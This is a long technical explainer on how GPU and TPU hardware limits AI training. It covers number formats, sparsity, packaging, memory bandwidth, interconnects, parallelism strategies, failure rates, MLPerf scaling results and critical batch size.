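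Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, down to a single bit. Dally still sees "room for a bunch of doublings" in GPU performance and says designers can go well below 4 bits. One method he describes cuts off the rare extreme values so that the available steps cover the common ones more finely, which makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. But he concedes that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step beyond FP4 will be harder than the earlier ones.

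### Skipping zeros

Many of a trained network's parameters are so close to zero that a developer can remove them with little harm. Hardware handles scattered zeros badly, so Nvidia's chips, which have supported sparsity since 2020, skip zeros only in a fixed pattern. The developer sets the two smallest of every four parameters to zero and trains the model a little more so the others make up for the loss. The chip stores only the remaining numbers and their positions. It uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, so it does half as many multiplications.

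Real speed-ups usually fall short of the doubling on the datasheet. *SpenseGPT* (2026) found speed-ups close to 2x on a B200 only for large matrices, and some small multiplications became slower. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measured a median gain of 6% on AMD's MI300A in 43 tests on a language model's layers, even with the parameters compressed in advance. When every multiplication included the compression, dense arithmetic was faster in all 43 tests.

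Training has that problem because the parameters change at every step and the chip has to compress them again. Training also uses each matrix in two orientations, and a matrix with the right pattern of zeros along its rows may not have it along its columns. Accuracy also falls if the developer skips the extra training. In the AMD study, deleting the smallest parameters without that training raised the model's perplexity, another measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 6.39 to 231.

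Researchers have tried training models that are sparse from the start. *ELAS* (2026) reports that early attempts were unreliable with modern training methods, and that a later attempt made training of the small model GPT-2 up to 1.2 times as fast. Another approach uses zeros in the intermediate results instead of in the parameters. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) found no loss of accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and made some of its operations up to 1.3 times as fast. But the accuracy test only simulated the sparse arithmetic, and training diverged in a version that left out one of the safeguards.

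Sparsity is unattractive for an expensive training run because it offers only a modest speed-up, adds work and risks failure. Nvidia also emphasizes it less in its latest designs. Sparsity doubles the B200's FP4 peak from 10 to 20 quadrillion operations a second, but raises the B300's only from 15 to 20.

### Taking area from other arithmetic

The B300 has the same number of transistors as the B200 and is made on the same process, yet it is 1.5 times as fast in FP4. To achieve this, Nvidia gave up speed in two other formats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. These were FP64, a 64-bit format used for scientific work such as physics simulations, and INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format that some finished AI models use. INT8 speed dropped from 4.5 to 0.3 quadrillion operations a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP64 speed in Nvidia's best chips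 had already peaked in 2022 with the H100.

A designer can make this exchange only once, because the B300 has little FP64 or INT8 throughput left to cut. The next cuts would be to formats that AI developers still use.

Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, seems to follow that course. Nvidia lists its FP16 speed as 4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1.6 times the B200's. For training, it lists 17.5 quadrillion in FP8 and 35 quadrillion in FP4, each 3.5 times the B200's speed in the same format. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives the chip 336 billion transistors, also 1.6 times the B200's count, on a newer 3-nanometre process. If that count is right, FP16 speed has grown only in line with the number of transistors, and only the shorter formats have gained more. A developer who still needs 16-bit arithmetic gets less than half of the advertised improvement.

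### Several dies and stacked memory in one package

Once a die has reached its maximum size, a designer can place another beside it. The B200 and B300 each contain two full-size dies joined by a link that carries 10 trillion bytes a second. That exceeds the bandwidth of the chip's main memory, and software can treat the two dies as one large GPU. Nvidia had put two dies on a board in earlier products such as the K80, but connected them through a much slower switch.

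A second die doubles both the speed and the amount of silicon, so it does not make an operation much cheaper. Dally says Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" with this step. The advantage is that data can pass between the two dies much faster than between separate packages.

The package also contains the main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. HBM is fast because it has very many wires. The B300's memory connection is 8,192 bits wide, so it can reach 8 trillion bytes a second with each wire carrying only about 7.8 billion bits a second. That many wires are practical only over very short distances, so the stacks sit right beside the processor. The B300 has eight 12-layer stacks, and each stack holds 36 GB.

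Taller stacks of HBM hold more data, and newer generations are faster. Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory as the B300 but 2.4 times the bandwidth, at 19.2 trillion bytes a second. Memory can therefore keep improving while the processor's transistors stay the same, although this depends on progress by memory manufacturers.

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, suggest that packaging has practical limits. Nvidia had intended to use four dies, but *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it went back to two because of "manufacturing execution concerns". Memory is also scarce. In August 2026 Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*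 (Wang, 2026) described a move from 12 layers per stack to eight. With layers of the same size, that would cut capacity by a third, but it need not reduce bandwidth, which depends on the wires at the bottom of the stack.

These are press reports about an unreleased product. The obstacles they describe are manufacturing difficulty, supply and price, which are not physical limits, so they may delay larger packages without ruling them out.

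### More power and liquid cooling

Giving a chip more power lets the designer run more circuits at once or run them faster. The B200's FP8 speed is 2.5 times the H200's, but its maximum power is 1.7 times as high, so it does only about 1.46 times as much work per watt.

Up to the B300, power rose mainly because packages got larger. The maximum power per die, including memory, is 700 watts for the H200, 600 for the B200 and 700 for the B300. Rubin appears to break this pattern, since AgentWiki lists a maximum of 1,800 to 2,300 watts for two dies, or about 900 to 1,150 each.

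Air can no longer easily carry this much heat away from closely packed chips. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as a litre of air. Nvidia uses liquid to cool its rack of 72 B300 GPUs, which together can draw about 100 kilowatts.

Cooling lets a chip use more power, but the data centre still has to supply the electricity. Where electricity is the limit, a higher-power chip helps only if it also does more work per watt. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips could run about 83,000 B200s or 71,000 B300s at full power. With B300s, the total FP4 speed would be 29% higher, but the total FP8 speed would be 14% lower, because each B300 uses more power than a B200 without being any faster in FP8.

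### When memory cannot keep up

All of these methods speed up arithmetic, which helps only if the memory can supply the numbers in time. How often the memory can keep up depends on the size of the matrices.

Take two n×n matrices in FP16. Their product has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the calculation needs 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which makes 3n² numbers. At two bytes each, that is 6n² bytes. The number of operations for each byte moved is therefore:

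**2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3**

The H200 can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to move one byte (989.5 ÷ 4.8), or about 400 per FP16 number. It reaches its peak only if n ÷ 3 is at least 206, which means matrices of at least about 620 by 620. At half that size, it spends half its time waiting for data. This is the best case, because it assumes every number crosses between the memory and the processor only once. Large matrices don't fit on the processor, so the program cuts them into tiles and loads some numbers repeatedly.

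The matrices in large language models are usually several thousand numbers wide, and training processes many tokens together, so most of the multiplications in training are well above this threshold. But the threshold rises when arithmetic speed improves faster than memory bandwidth. A B200 needs about 312 operations per byte in FP16, or matrices of roughly 940 by 940. A B300 needs 1,875 in FP4, or matrices of about 2,800 by 2,800 if it writes its results in 16 bits, as is normal.

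Running a trained model requires moving much more data from memory per operation. The model can process a user's whole prompt at once, but it generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip multiplies every matrix in the model by a single column of numbers. For an n×n matrix, this takes 2n² operations and moves 2n² bytes from memory, or one operation per byte. An H200 generating tokens for one user reaches 1/206 of its peak computing speed, about 0.5%.

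The speed of the answer then depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth. A model with 60 billion parameters takes up 120 GB in FP16. An H200 needs 25 milliseconds to read that much, so it can produce at most 40 tokens a second for one user, and faster arithmetic would not help. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, so it can write such answers up to 43% faster.

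Operators can also serve many users together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. With about 200 users, the H200 would have enough arithmetic to do to use its full computing capacity. In practice some of that capacity still goes unused, because the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each user's conversation.

Shorter numbers help here because they take less time to read and leave memory free for more users. On a B200, *ReQAT* (2026) measured speeds in FP4 up to 3.13 times those in BF16. FP4 was only 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast when there was enough memory for the same number of users in either format.

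### Which gains a designer can repeat

The methods that made each operation more efficient are nearly used up. Instruction overhead is down to about a tenth, and Nvidia has already removed most of the FP64 and INT8 circuits from the B300. A format shorter than 4 bits would speed up training only slightly unless the rest of the work also became faster. Sparsity could in theory still provide another factor of 2, but developers have had hardware that supports it for six years and seldom use it for training.

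Designers can still add dies and improve the memory. More memory bandwidth would especially help with running models, which leaves many of the arithmetic units on today's chips idle. Adding dies raises the peak speed of every kind of work, but it increases silicon and power use almost as much. Two dies in one package do about as much arithmetic as two separate chips, so the larger package is worth the difficulty of building it mainly because its dies can exchange data faster than separate chips can.

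## Joining chips and dividing a training run among them

The two dies inside a B300 can exchange 10 trillion bytes a second. Two B300s in the same rack can exchange 1.8 trillion, and two in different racks only 0.2 trillion. A leading training run needs thousands of these chips, so its speed depends on keeping the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

### Two layers of network

Large AI systems have two layers of network. Very fast links join a limited number of chips into a group, which software can treat almost as one chip. A slower network joins the groups into a cluster.

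Each of Nvidia's groups fills one rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 Rubin GPUs, and its predecessor, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 B300s. In both, links called NVLink connect every GPU to a set of switches, so any GPU can send data to any other at full speed. Google groups 9,600 of its TPU 8t training chips into one "pod" (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026). The table gives speeds in one direction.

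| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | TPU 8t pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the group | 72 | 72 | 9,600 |
| Link speed per chip inside the group | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Link speed per chip outside the group | 100 GB/s | 225 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Memory in the group | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | about 2,000 TB |
| FP4 peak of the group (10¹⁸ operations a second) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 121 |

The Rubin speeds come from NVIDIA's product page. Its technical description of the platform gives a higher NVLink speed, equal to 1,800 GB/s each way. For the TPU, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) lists 19.2 trillion bits a second inside the pod and 400 billion outside. The table is based on the assumption that the 19.2 trillion figure counts both directions.

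The speeds inside the groups are not fully comparable, because a Rubin GPU can send data at 1,500 GB/s to any other GPU in the rack, while a TPU 8t has direct links only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Data for a more distant TPU has to pass through the chips in between.

### Copper, optics and switches

Copper cable limits the size of Nvidia's groups of GPUs. It is cheap and needs little power, but at 200 billion bits a second per pair of wires, the signal stays readable for only a metre or two. All 72 GPUs therefore have to sit close together, and the rack has to cool them. AgentWiki lists 1,800 to 2,300 watts for each Rubin GPU, so 72 of them would draw 130 to 166 kilowatts.

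Optical fibre reaches much further, but each end needs a transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light and back. Transceivers cost money, use power and can fail. A Rubin GPU sends almost seven times as much data over NVLink as over the outside network, so putting both on fibre would take nearly eight times as many transceivers as the outside network alone, if all ran at the same speed.

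Nvidia is reducing its network's power use by moving the optical parts next to the switch chip. The company says the shorter path cuts signal loss from about 22 decibels to 4, so the signal weakens by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 160. It says this makes the network about five times as power-efficient. So far it offers this design for the network between racks.

Google can join 9,600 chips because it doesn't link every chip directly to every other. It arranges them in a 3D torus, a grid in which each row of chips wraps around into a ring. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that optical switches join the racks and that a full pod has 300 of them.

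The disadvantage of a torus is that messages between distant chips must cross many links. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is half a ring away in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. A 9,600-chip torus could measure 20 by 20 by 24, which would put the farthest chip 32 hops away. A message between two random chips in the smaller torus crosses about eight links on average, so it uses about eight times as much link capacity as a message to a neighbour. For the TPU 8i, its chip for running finished models, Google chose a different layout that needs at most seven hops among 1,024 chips. It uses copper links inside each group of 32 chips and optical links between groups.

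Between groups, the number of ports on each switch sets the limit. In a two-layer network, each lower switch uses half its ports for chips and half for the upper layer, and each upper switch connects once to every lower one. With k ports per switch, there can be k lower switches with k/2 chips each:

**largest two-layer network = k² ÷ 2 chips**

Nvidia's newest Ethernet switch chip carries 102.4 trillion bits a second. Two layers of these switches can connect 8,192 AI chips if each switch is divided into 128 ports of 800 billion bits a second, or 131,072 if it is divided into 512 ports of 200 billion. Each AI chip can make up for the slower ports by joining several such networks in parallel. Google's new Virgo network also uses two layers and several parallel networks, and it links more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. A third layer can connect even more chips, but it requires more switches and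 transceivers and lengthens delays.

### One training step

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the computer works through the model's layers in reverse to find every parameter's gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would change the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Of the usual six operations per parameter per token, the forward pass takes about two and the backward pass about four.

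Storing a large model during training takes several chips. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient takes another 2, and the optimiser uses 12 more to keep a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes up 1,600 GB, while an H200 has 141 GB of memory.

Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips send | How often |
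|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the batch | Gradients | Once a step |
| Sharding | A share of the stored numbers | Gradients and parameters | Once a step or in every layer |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every large matrix | Partial results | Several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Results at the boundaries | Once per small batch, each way |
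| Expert parallelism | Some of the sub-networks | Tokens | Several times in every expert layer |
| Sequence parallelism | A piece of each long text | Data for attention | In every layer |

To see how much traffic each one creates, suppose 1,024 H200s train a model with 100 billion parameters on 4 million tokens a step. The model has 80 layers and represents each token with 10,240 numbers. The chips sit in servers of eight, and each chip has a bandwidth in each direction of 450 GB/s within its server and 50 GB/s to other servers.

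The step takes 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take 2.4 seconds at the chips' dense FP16 peak. If the chips reach half of that peak when they never have to wait for the network, the arithmetic takes 4.7 seconds, including about 3.2 for the backward pass.

### Data parallelism and the gradient exchange

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. The copies compute different gradients, so they have to sum them before the optimiser can make the same change to every copy.

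A ring exchange does this without sending everything to one place. With four copies on four chips, each chip cuts its gradients into quarters. In each of three rounds, every chip passes one quarter to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it. Each chip then holds the finished total for one quarter, and three more rounds carry the totals to the rest. Every chip has sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the gradients. For N chips the amount is:

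**data sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients**

With many chips, each one sends almost twice the size of the gradients, and this amount hardly grows as more chips join. The model in the example has 200 GB of gradients in FP16, so each chip sends about 400 GB. At 50 GB/s this takes 8 seconds, longer than all the arithmetic in the step. At 450 GB/s it takes 0.9 seconds, but that speed is available only if all the copies of the model are in the same tightly linked group.

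Dividing each copy of the model across the eight chips in a server solves most of the problem. Each chip then has an eighth of the gradients, 25 GB, and sends about 50 GB over its own network connection. All eight connections work at once, so the exchange takes 1 second instead of 8.

The chips can do most of that 1-second exchange while they are still computing. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, so the chips can start exchanging those while they compute the gradients of the layer before it. The backward pass takes 3.2 seconds, so a 1-second exchange fits within it, and the chips wait only for the exchange of the gradients computed at the end. An 8-second exchange would outlast the backward pass by almost 5 seconds.

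Switches can also reduce traffic by adding up the gradients, so that each chip has to send them only once. NVIDIA says that NVLink switches with this feature cut the traffic of gradient exchanges by up to 50%.

Faster arithmetic makes it harder to overlap communication with computation. An H200 can do about 20,000 FP16 operations in the time it takes to send one byte to another server, and a Rubin GPU can do about 18,000, so Nvidia's network between servers has kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic. In FP8, the number rises from about 40,000 on the H200 to 78,000 on Rubin. A developer who switches to arithmetic in a shorter format but still exchanges 16-bit gradients has less computing time in which to send the same data.

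### Sharding what the chips store

Dividing the model over eight chips still leaves 200 GB on each, more than an H200 can hold. The optimiser's records take up three quarters of that, and in plain data parallelism every copy of the model keeps an identical set.

Sharding removes the duplicates. The example has 128 copies of the model, so each copy can keep the records for 1/128 of the parameters. This adds no traffic. Halfway through the ring exchange, each chip already holds the finished gradients for its own piece. It updates those parameters, then sends out the new values instead of the gradients in the second half of the exchange. Each chip then stores 1.2 GB of optimiser records instead of 150 GB, and its total falls from 200 GB to 51 GB.

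Engineers can also split the parameters and gradients among the chips, so that no chip permanently stores a full copy of either. Each chip then has to collect a layer's parameters from the others just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. This raises traffic from twice the size of the model to three times.

If the 1,024 chips used only this method, without dividing individual matrices, each would send 600 GB a step, which would take 12 seconds at 50 GB/s. A larger batch would add arithmetic but no traffic, and at about 10 million tokens a step the arithmetic would take as long as the sending. But beyond some batch size each extra token improves the model less, so developers cannot keep enlarging the batch without wasting computation.

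### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among several chips. For two multiplications in a row, each chip takes some of the columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It can do both multiplications without data from the other chips, but it ends up with only part of the sum for every number in the result. The chips have to add their partial results before they can go on.

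A typical layer has two such pairs, one for attention and one for the rest of the layer. Each pair needs one exchange in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, so 80 layers need 320 exchanges a step.

Each eight-chip server in the example handles 31,250 tokens per step. At 10,240 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, one exchange covers 640 MB. By the ring formula, each chip sends 1.75 times that, or 1.12 GB per exchange and 358 GB per step. Sending that total takes 0.8 seconds at 450 GB/s and 7.2 seconds at 50 GB/s.

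These exchanges are hard to hide, because the next multiplication needs the result. The table counts all of that time as waiting:

| Arrangement | Time waiting for the network | Step time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor traffic inside the server, gradient exchange hidden | 0.8 s | 5.5 s | 43% |
| Tensor traffic inside the server, gradient exchange not hidden | 1.8 s | 6.5 s | 36% |
| Tensor traffic between servers, gradient exchange hidden | 7.2 s | 11.9 s | 20% |

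The same chips running the same model lose more than half their speed if tensor-parallel traffic has to use the slower network between groups. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within each tightly linked group and use data parallelism between groups. A legal cap on a chip's link speed would hurt tensor parallelism most.

In a larger group, engineers can use the additional chips for other traffic instead of cutting the matrices into more slices. With more slices, each chip would do less arithmetic but send almost as much data, and its multiplications might become too small to run efficiently.

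### Pipeline parallelism and its idle time

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, several consecutive layers, which form one stage of the pipeline. Each stage passes only the output of its last layer to the next stage, so this method creates little traffic and works well between groups. In the example, one boundary between stages would carry 640 MB forward and 640 MB back for every 31,250 tokens.

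Its cost is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first data arrives, and the first stage runs out of new work before the last one finishes. Engineers shorten these gaps by cutting the batch into small pieces called micro-batches, so that all the stages can work on different pieces at once. If there are p stages and m micro-batches, and every stage takes equally long, then:

**share of time idle = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)**

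In a pipeline with 8 stages and 8 micro-batches, each stage is idle for 7/15 of the time, or 47%. With 32 micro-batches the share falls to 18%, and with 128 it falls to 5%. But if a fixed batch is divided into too many micro-batches, each one is too small to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Engineers can also give each chip several separate blocks of layers, so that data passes through the same chips more than once. With v blocks per chip, the m in the formula becomes v × m. With eight stages, 32 micro-batches and four blocks per chip, the chips are idle for 5% of the time instead of 18%, but they pass data to one another about four times as often.

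### Experts and long texts

Expert parallelism places the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In every expert layer, the chips send each token to its experts and then return the results, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. If each token uses eight experts, the chips send up to eight copies of it and return up to eight results.

This traffic is much less regular than a ring exchange, because any chip may need to send data to any other and the pattern changes with the text. That favours Nvidia's racks, where every GPU can reach every other through a switch, and explains why Google wanted fewer hops for the TPU 8i. In its speed tests, NVIDIA (2026) moved most of this data while the chips were computing, which kept it from adding to the run time. Uneven demand can still cause delays. If one chip's experts receive twice their share of tokens, that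 chip takes twice as long and the others must wait.

Sequence parallelism divides the text among chips. A document of 131,072 tokens may produce more intermediate results than one chip can hold, but 16 chips can take 8,192 tokens each. The chips can do most of the work separately, but attention compares each token with earlier ones, so they have to share data about their tokens in every layer. Meta calls this method context parallelism, and some software uses "sequence parallelism" for a narrower technique that splits up the steps tensor parallelism does not divide.

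### What large runs have achieved

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large training run in unusual detail. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s. At full scale, it used tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server, 16 pipeline stages, and 128 copies of the model (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384).

Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the number of chips, so each copy of the model received 16 sequences a step instead of 32. With one sequence per micro-batch, each stage of a basic 16-stage pipeline would have been idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each chip several blocks of layers. When it trained on texts of 131,072 tokens, which also required sequence parallelism, utilisation fell to 38%.

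Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unplanned stops to hardware, most often the GPUs and their memory, while network switches and cables caused about 8%. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because the system regularly saved its progress and could restart from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

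Those figures imply that the run lost less than 17 minutes to an average stop. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and losing 17 minutes each time would waste more than half of the run. Very large clusters therefore need much faster recovery or more reliable parts.

Google designed the TPU 8t to handle chip failures. According to ServeTheHome, its optical switches can disconnect a failed chip and connect a spare, after which the job restarts from a checkpoint. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, gives a target of more than 97% productive time. This is a design goal, whereas Meta's 90% comes from an actual run.

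Productive time and utilisation measure different losses, so an estimate of a run's compute has to include both. At 41% utilisation for 90% of the time, Meta's chips would have averaged 37% of their peak over the whole run.

In more recent tests, chips are much faster but utilisation is no higher. NVIDIA reports that each GPU in a GB300 NVL72 performed 1,025 trillion operations a second when training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Meta's chips had averaged about 400 trillion. NVIDIA's figure is 41% of the B300's dense FP16 peak but about 20% of its FP8 peak. An analyst who applied Meta's 41% to the FP8 peak would overestimate the compute by a factor of two.

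### Scaling in the MLPerf tests

Koparkar (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that MLPerf's training tests measure how quickly a whole system can train a model to a set accuracy. The latest round, v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin kept above 97% efficiency when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, so four times as many chips did almost 3.9 times as much work.

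That matches NVIDIA's tests of the GB300 NVL72, in which each GPU kept 97% to 98.5% of its speed over the same range, depending on the software. So spreading a run across racks slows each GPU very little at this size. But 1,024 GPUs fill only about 14 racks, and a leading training run needs far more.

Results from the previous round, v6.0, cover larger systems. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), one participant gives these times for DeepSeek-V3:

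| GPUs | Time in minutes | Speed-up from the last doubling | Efficiency compared with 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | – | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79× | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53× | 69% |

Four times as many GPUs were only 2.7 times as fast, though the participant calls this near-linear. If a fixed delay explained all the time lost in the first doubling, it would have been 0.64 minutes, and the largest system would have finished in about 1.87 minutes. It took longer, so some other overhead grew with the number of chips.

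These times probably exaggerate the problem for a real training run, because a fixed delay matters much more in a two-minute test than in a run of several months. Using more chips also often means using a larger batch, and the model may then need more text to reach the same accuracy. This lowers this kind of efficiency even if every chip works at full speed, but tests that only count tokens per second don't measure that loss. An estimate for a new cluster should therefore use token speed to find how many operations the chips will perform, and time to a given accuracy to find how useful those operations are.

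In v6.1 Nvidia also ran DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300 GPUs, the fastest result for that model. Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 system across the seven tests. Its peak speed is 2.3 times as high in FP4 and 3.5 times as high in FP8, so its measured speed rose less than its peak speed. Google (2026) submitted ten results, some on its older Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs. These results do not test its claim that the TPU 8t scales almost linearly to a million chips.

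### Signs of a badly divided run

A drop in speed per chip is usually the first sign of trouble. An engineer can find where it starts by measuring tokens per second per chip on one group of chips, then on two, four and eight groups. If the speed drops as soon as the job spreads to a second group, data that should stay on the fast links within a group is probably crossing the slower network between groups.

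A record of what each chip does during a step helps to find why chips sit idle. If there are too few micro-batches, the pipeline stages sit idle in turn at the start and end of the step. If the gradient exchange takes too long, all the chips wait together after the backward pass. Short gaps in every layer suggest slow tensor exchanges. A few busy chips among many waiting ones suggest that some experts receive too many tokens.

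A single slow chip, or straggler, can also slow a run. In most large runs, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so the rest wait for the slowest. If one chip out of 10,000 takes 20% longer than the others on each step, the whole run loses a sixth of its speed, the same as losing 1,667 chips.

Random delays also become more common as the number of chips grows. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any one step. With 1,000 chips, about 10% of steps include at least one delay, and with 10,000 chips, 63% do. Engineers can test whether a slow chip is faulty by giving its work to another chip. If the delay stays with the original chip, the hardware is at fault, but if the new chip is just as slow, the work is divided unevenly.

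Standard monitoring tools can hide this inefficiency. The "GPU utilisation" they display is usually the share of time a chip is running any program, including one that is only waiting for data from other chips. A badly divided run can therefore show close to 100% utilisation while the chips do arithmetic at 20% of their peak rate.

Electricity use is harder to disguise, because a waiting chip draws less power than one doing arithmetic. Meta found that when its chips all paused or resumed together, for example to save a checkpoint or finish an exchange of data, the data centre's demand could rise or fall by tens of megawatts. An outsider who detects such swings may be able to tell that thousands of chips are working on one job, but not how much of the chips' peak performance the job uses.

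Poor software can waste more compute than a slow network. NVIDIA made DeepSeek-V3 train nearly ten times as fast on 256 GB300 GPUs within six months by improving only the software. A developer with fewer or older chips may therefore still gain a lot by dividing and programming the work better.

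## Finding where more chips stop helping

Once a cluster reaches a certain size, adding chips barely shortens a training run. The cause may be the training algorithm, the network, failing hardware or the electricity supply, and fixing one does little to fix the others. The checks below start with limits in the mathematics of training and end with power and money.

### Work that has to happen in order

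Suppose a job would take one chip 10,000 hours. One of those hours is work that has to happen in order, so extra chips can't speed it up. The other 9,999 hours of work can be split evenly among any number of chips.

| Chips | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 hours | 909× |
| 10,000 | 2.0 hours | 5,000× |
| 100,000 | 1.1 hours | 9,091× |

Ten times as many chips, going from 10,000 to 100,000, do not even double the speed. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

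**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

Here N is the number of chips and s is the share of the work that has to happen in order. The speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ s, which is 10,000 in this case.

An engineer can estimate s by timing the same job on two sizes of cluster, but a poor network produces similar timings. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that training jobs often speed up well over a few servers and then level off, and that the network causes many of these failures. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning servers to a job at random, regardless of their location, can make the job two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

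In training, the model's layers have to run one after another, and each step has to start from the parameters the previous step produced. The number of steps equals the training tokens divided by the tokens in each batch, so a developer with more chips can enlarge the batch and take fewer steps.

### Batches that are too large

Ideally the optimiser would follow the gradient for all the training text, but a batch gives only an estimate of it, much as a poll estimates the views of all voters from a sample. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, so the optimiser can take a bigger step. Once the estimate is accurate enough, further examples barely change it, and the chips that process them add almost nothing.

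Sam McCandlish and colleagues introduced the critical batch size in 2018 to mark where this waste becomes serious. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use their equation to work out what a batch of size B costs:

**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B ÷ critical batch size)**

**steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ B)**

| Batch size (critical = 1) | Tokens (minimum = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) |
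|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

If a developer training at the critical batch size uses ten times as many chips to process batches ten times as large, the run finishes 1.8 times as fast but uses 5.5 times as much compute.

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. Four times the data allows about twice the batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly on model size.

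Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size more directly. They took saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training and continued each with several batch sizes. The largest batch that did no harm was close to zero at the start, grew quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them later, the team trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly lower loss. The method McCandlish and colleagues had proposed for predicting the critical size from the noise in the gradients gave estimates several orders of magnitude too low.

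The levelling-off makes long forecasts uncertain. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extends the square-root law to a run on 2,000 trillion tokens and estimates a critical batch of 1.1 billion. If the levelling-off persists in longer runs, the true figure could be far lower. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curves would produce the square-root law.

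Actual batches are still much smaller than a billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's reached 63 million. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports a batch size of 46.1 million throughout an 18-trillion-token run. The square-root law would put the critical size for that run at roughly 100 million. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which handle large batches better. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that if each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes only about 3% of the batch, so most of the parameters still learn from a small batch.

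### When chips wait for data

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how large a three-month run could become before its chips spent too much time waiting. They modelled a neural network as a stack of matrix multiplications, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and used a program to search for the fastest way to divide the work among eight-chip H100 servers. The model leaves out chip failures and assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens, so real runs would probably reach the limits sooner.

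Adding chips starts to help less when their number grows faster than the matrices and the batch. Each chip then multiplies smaller matrices, so it has to fetch more data per operation from its own memory and from other chips.

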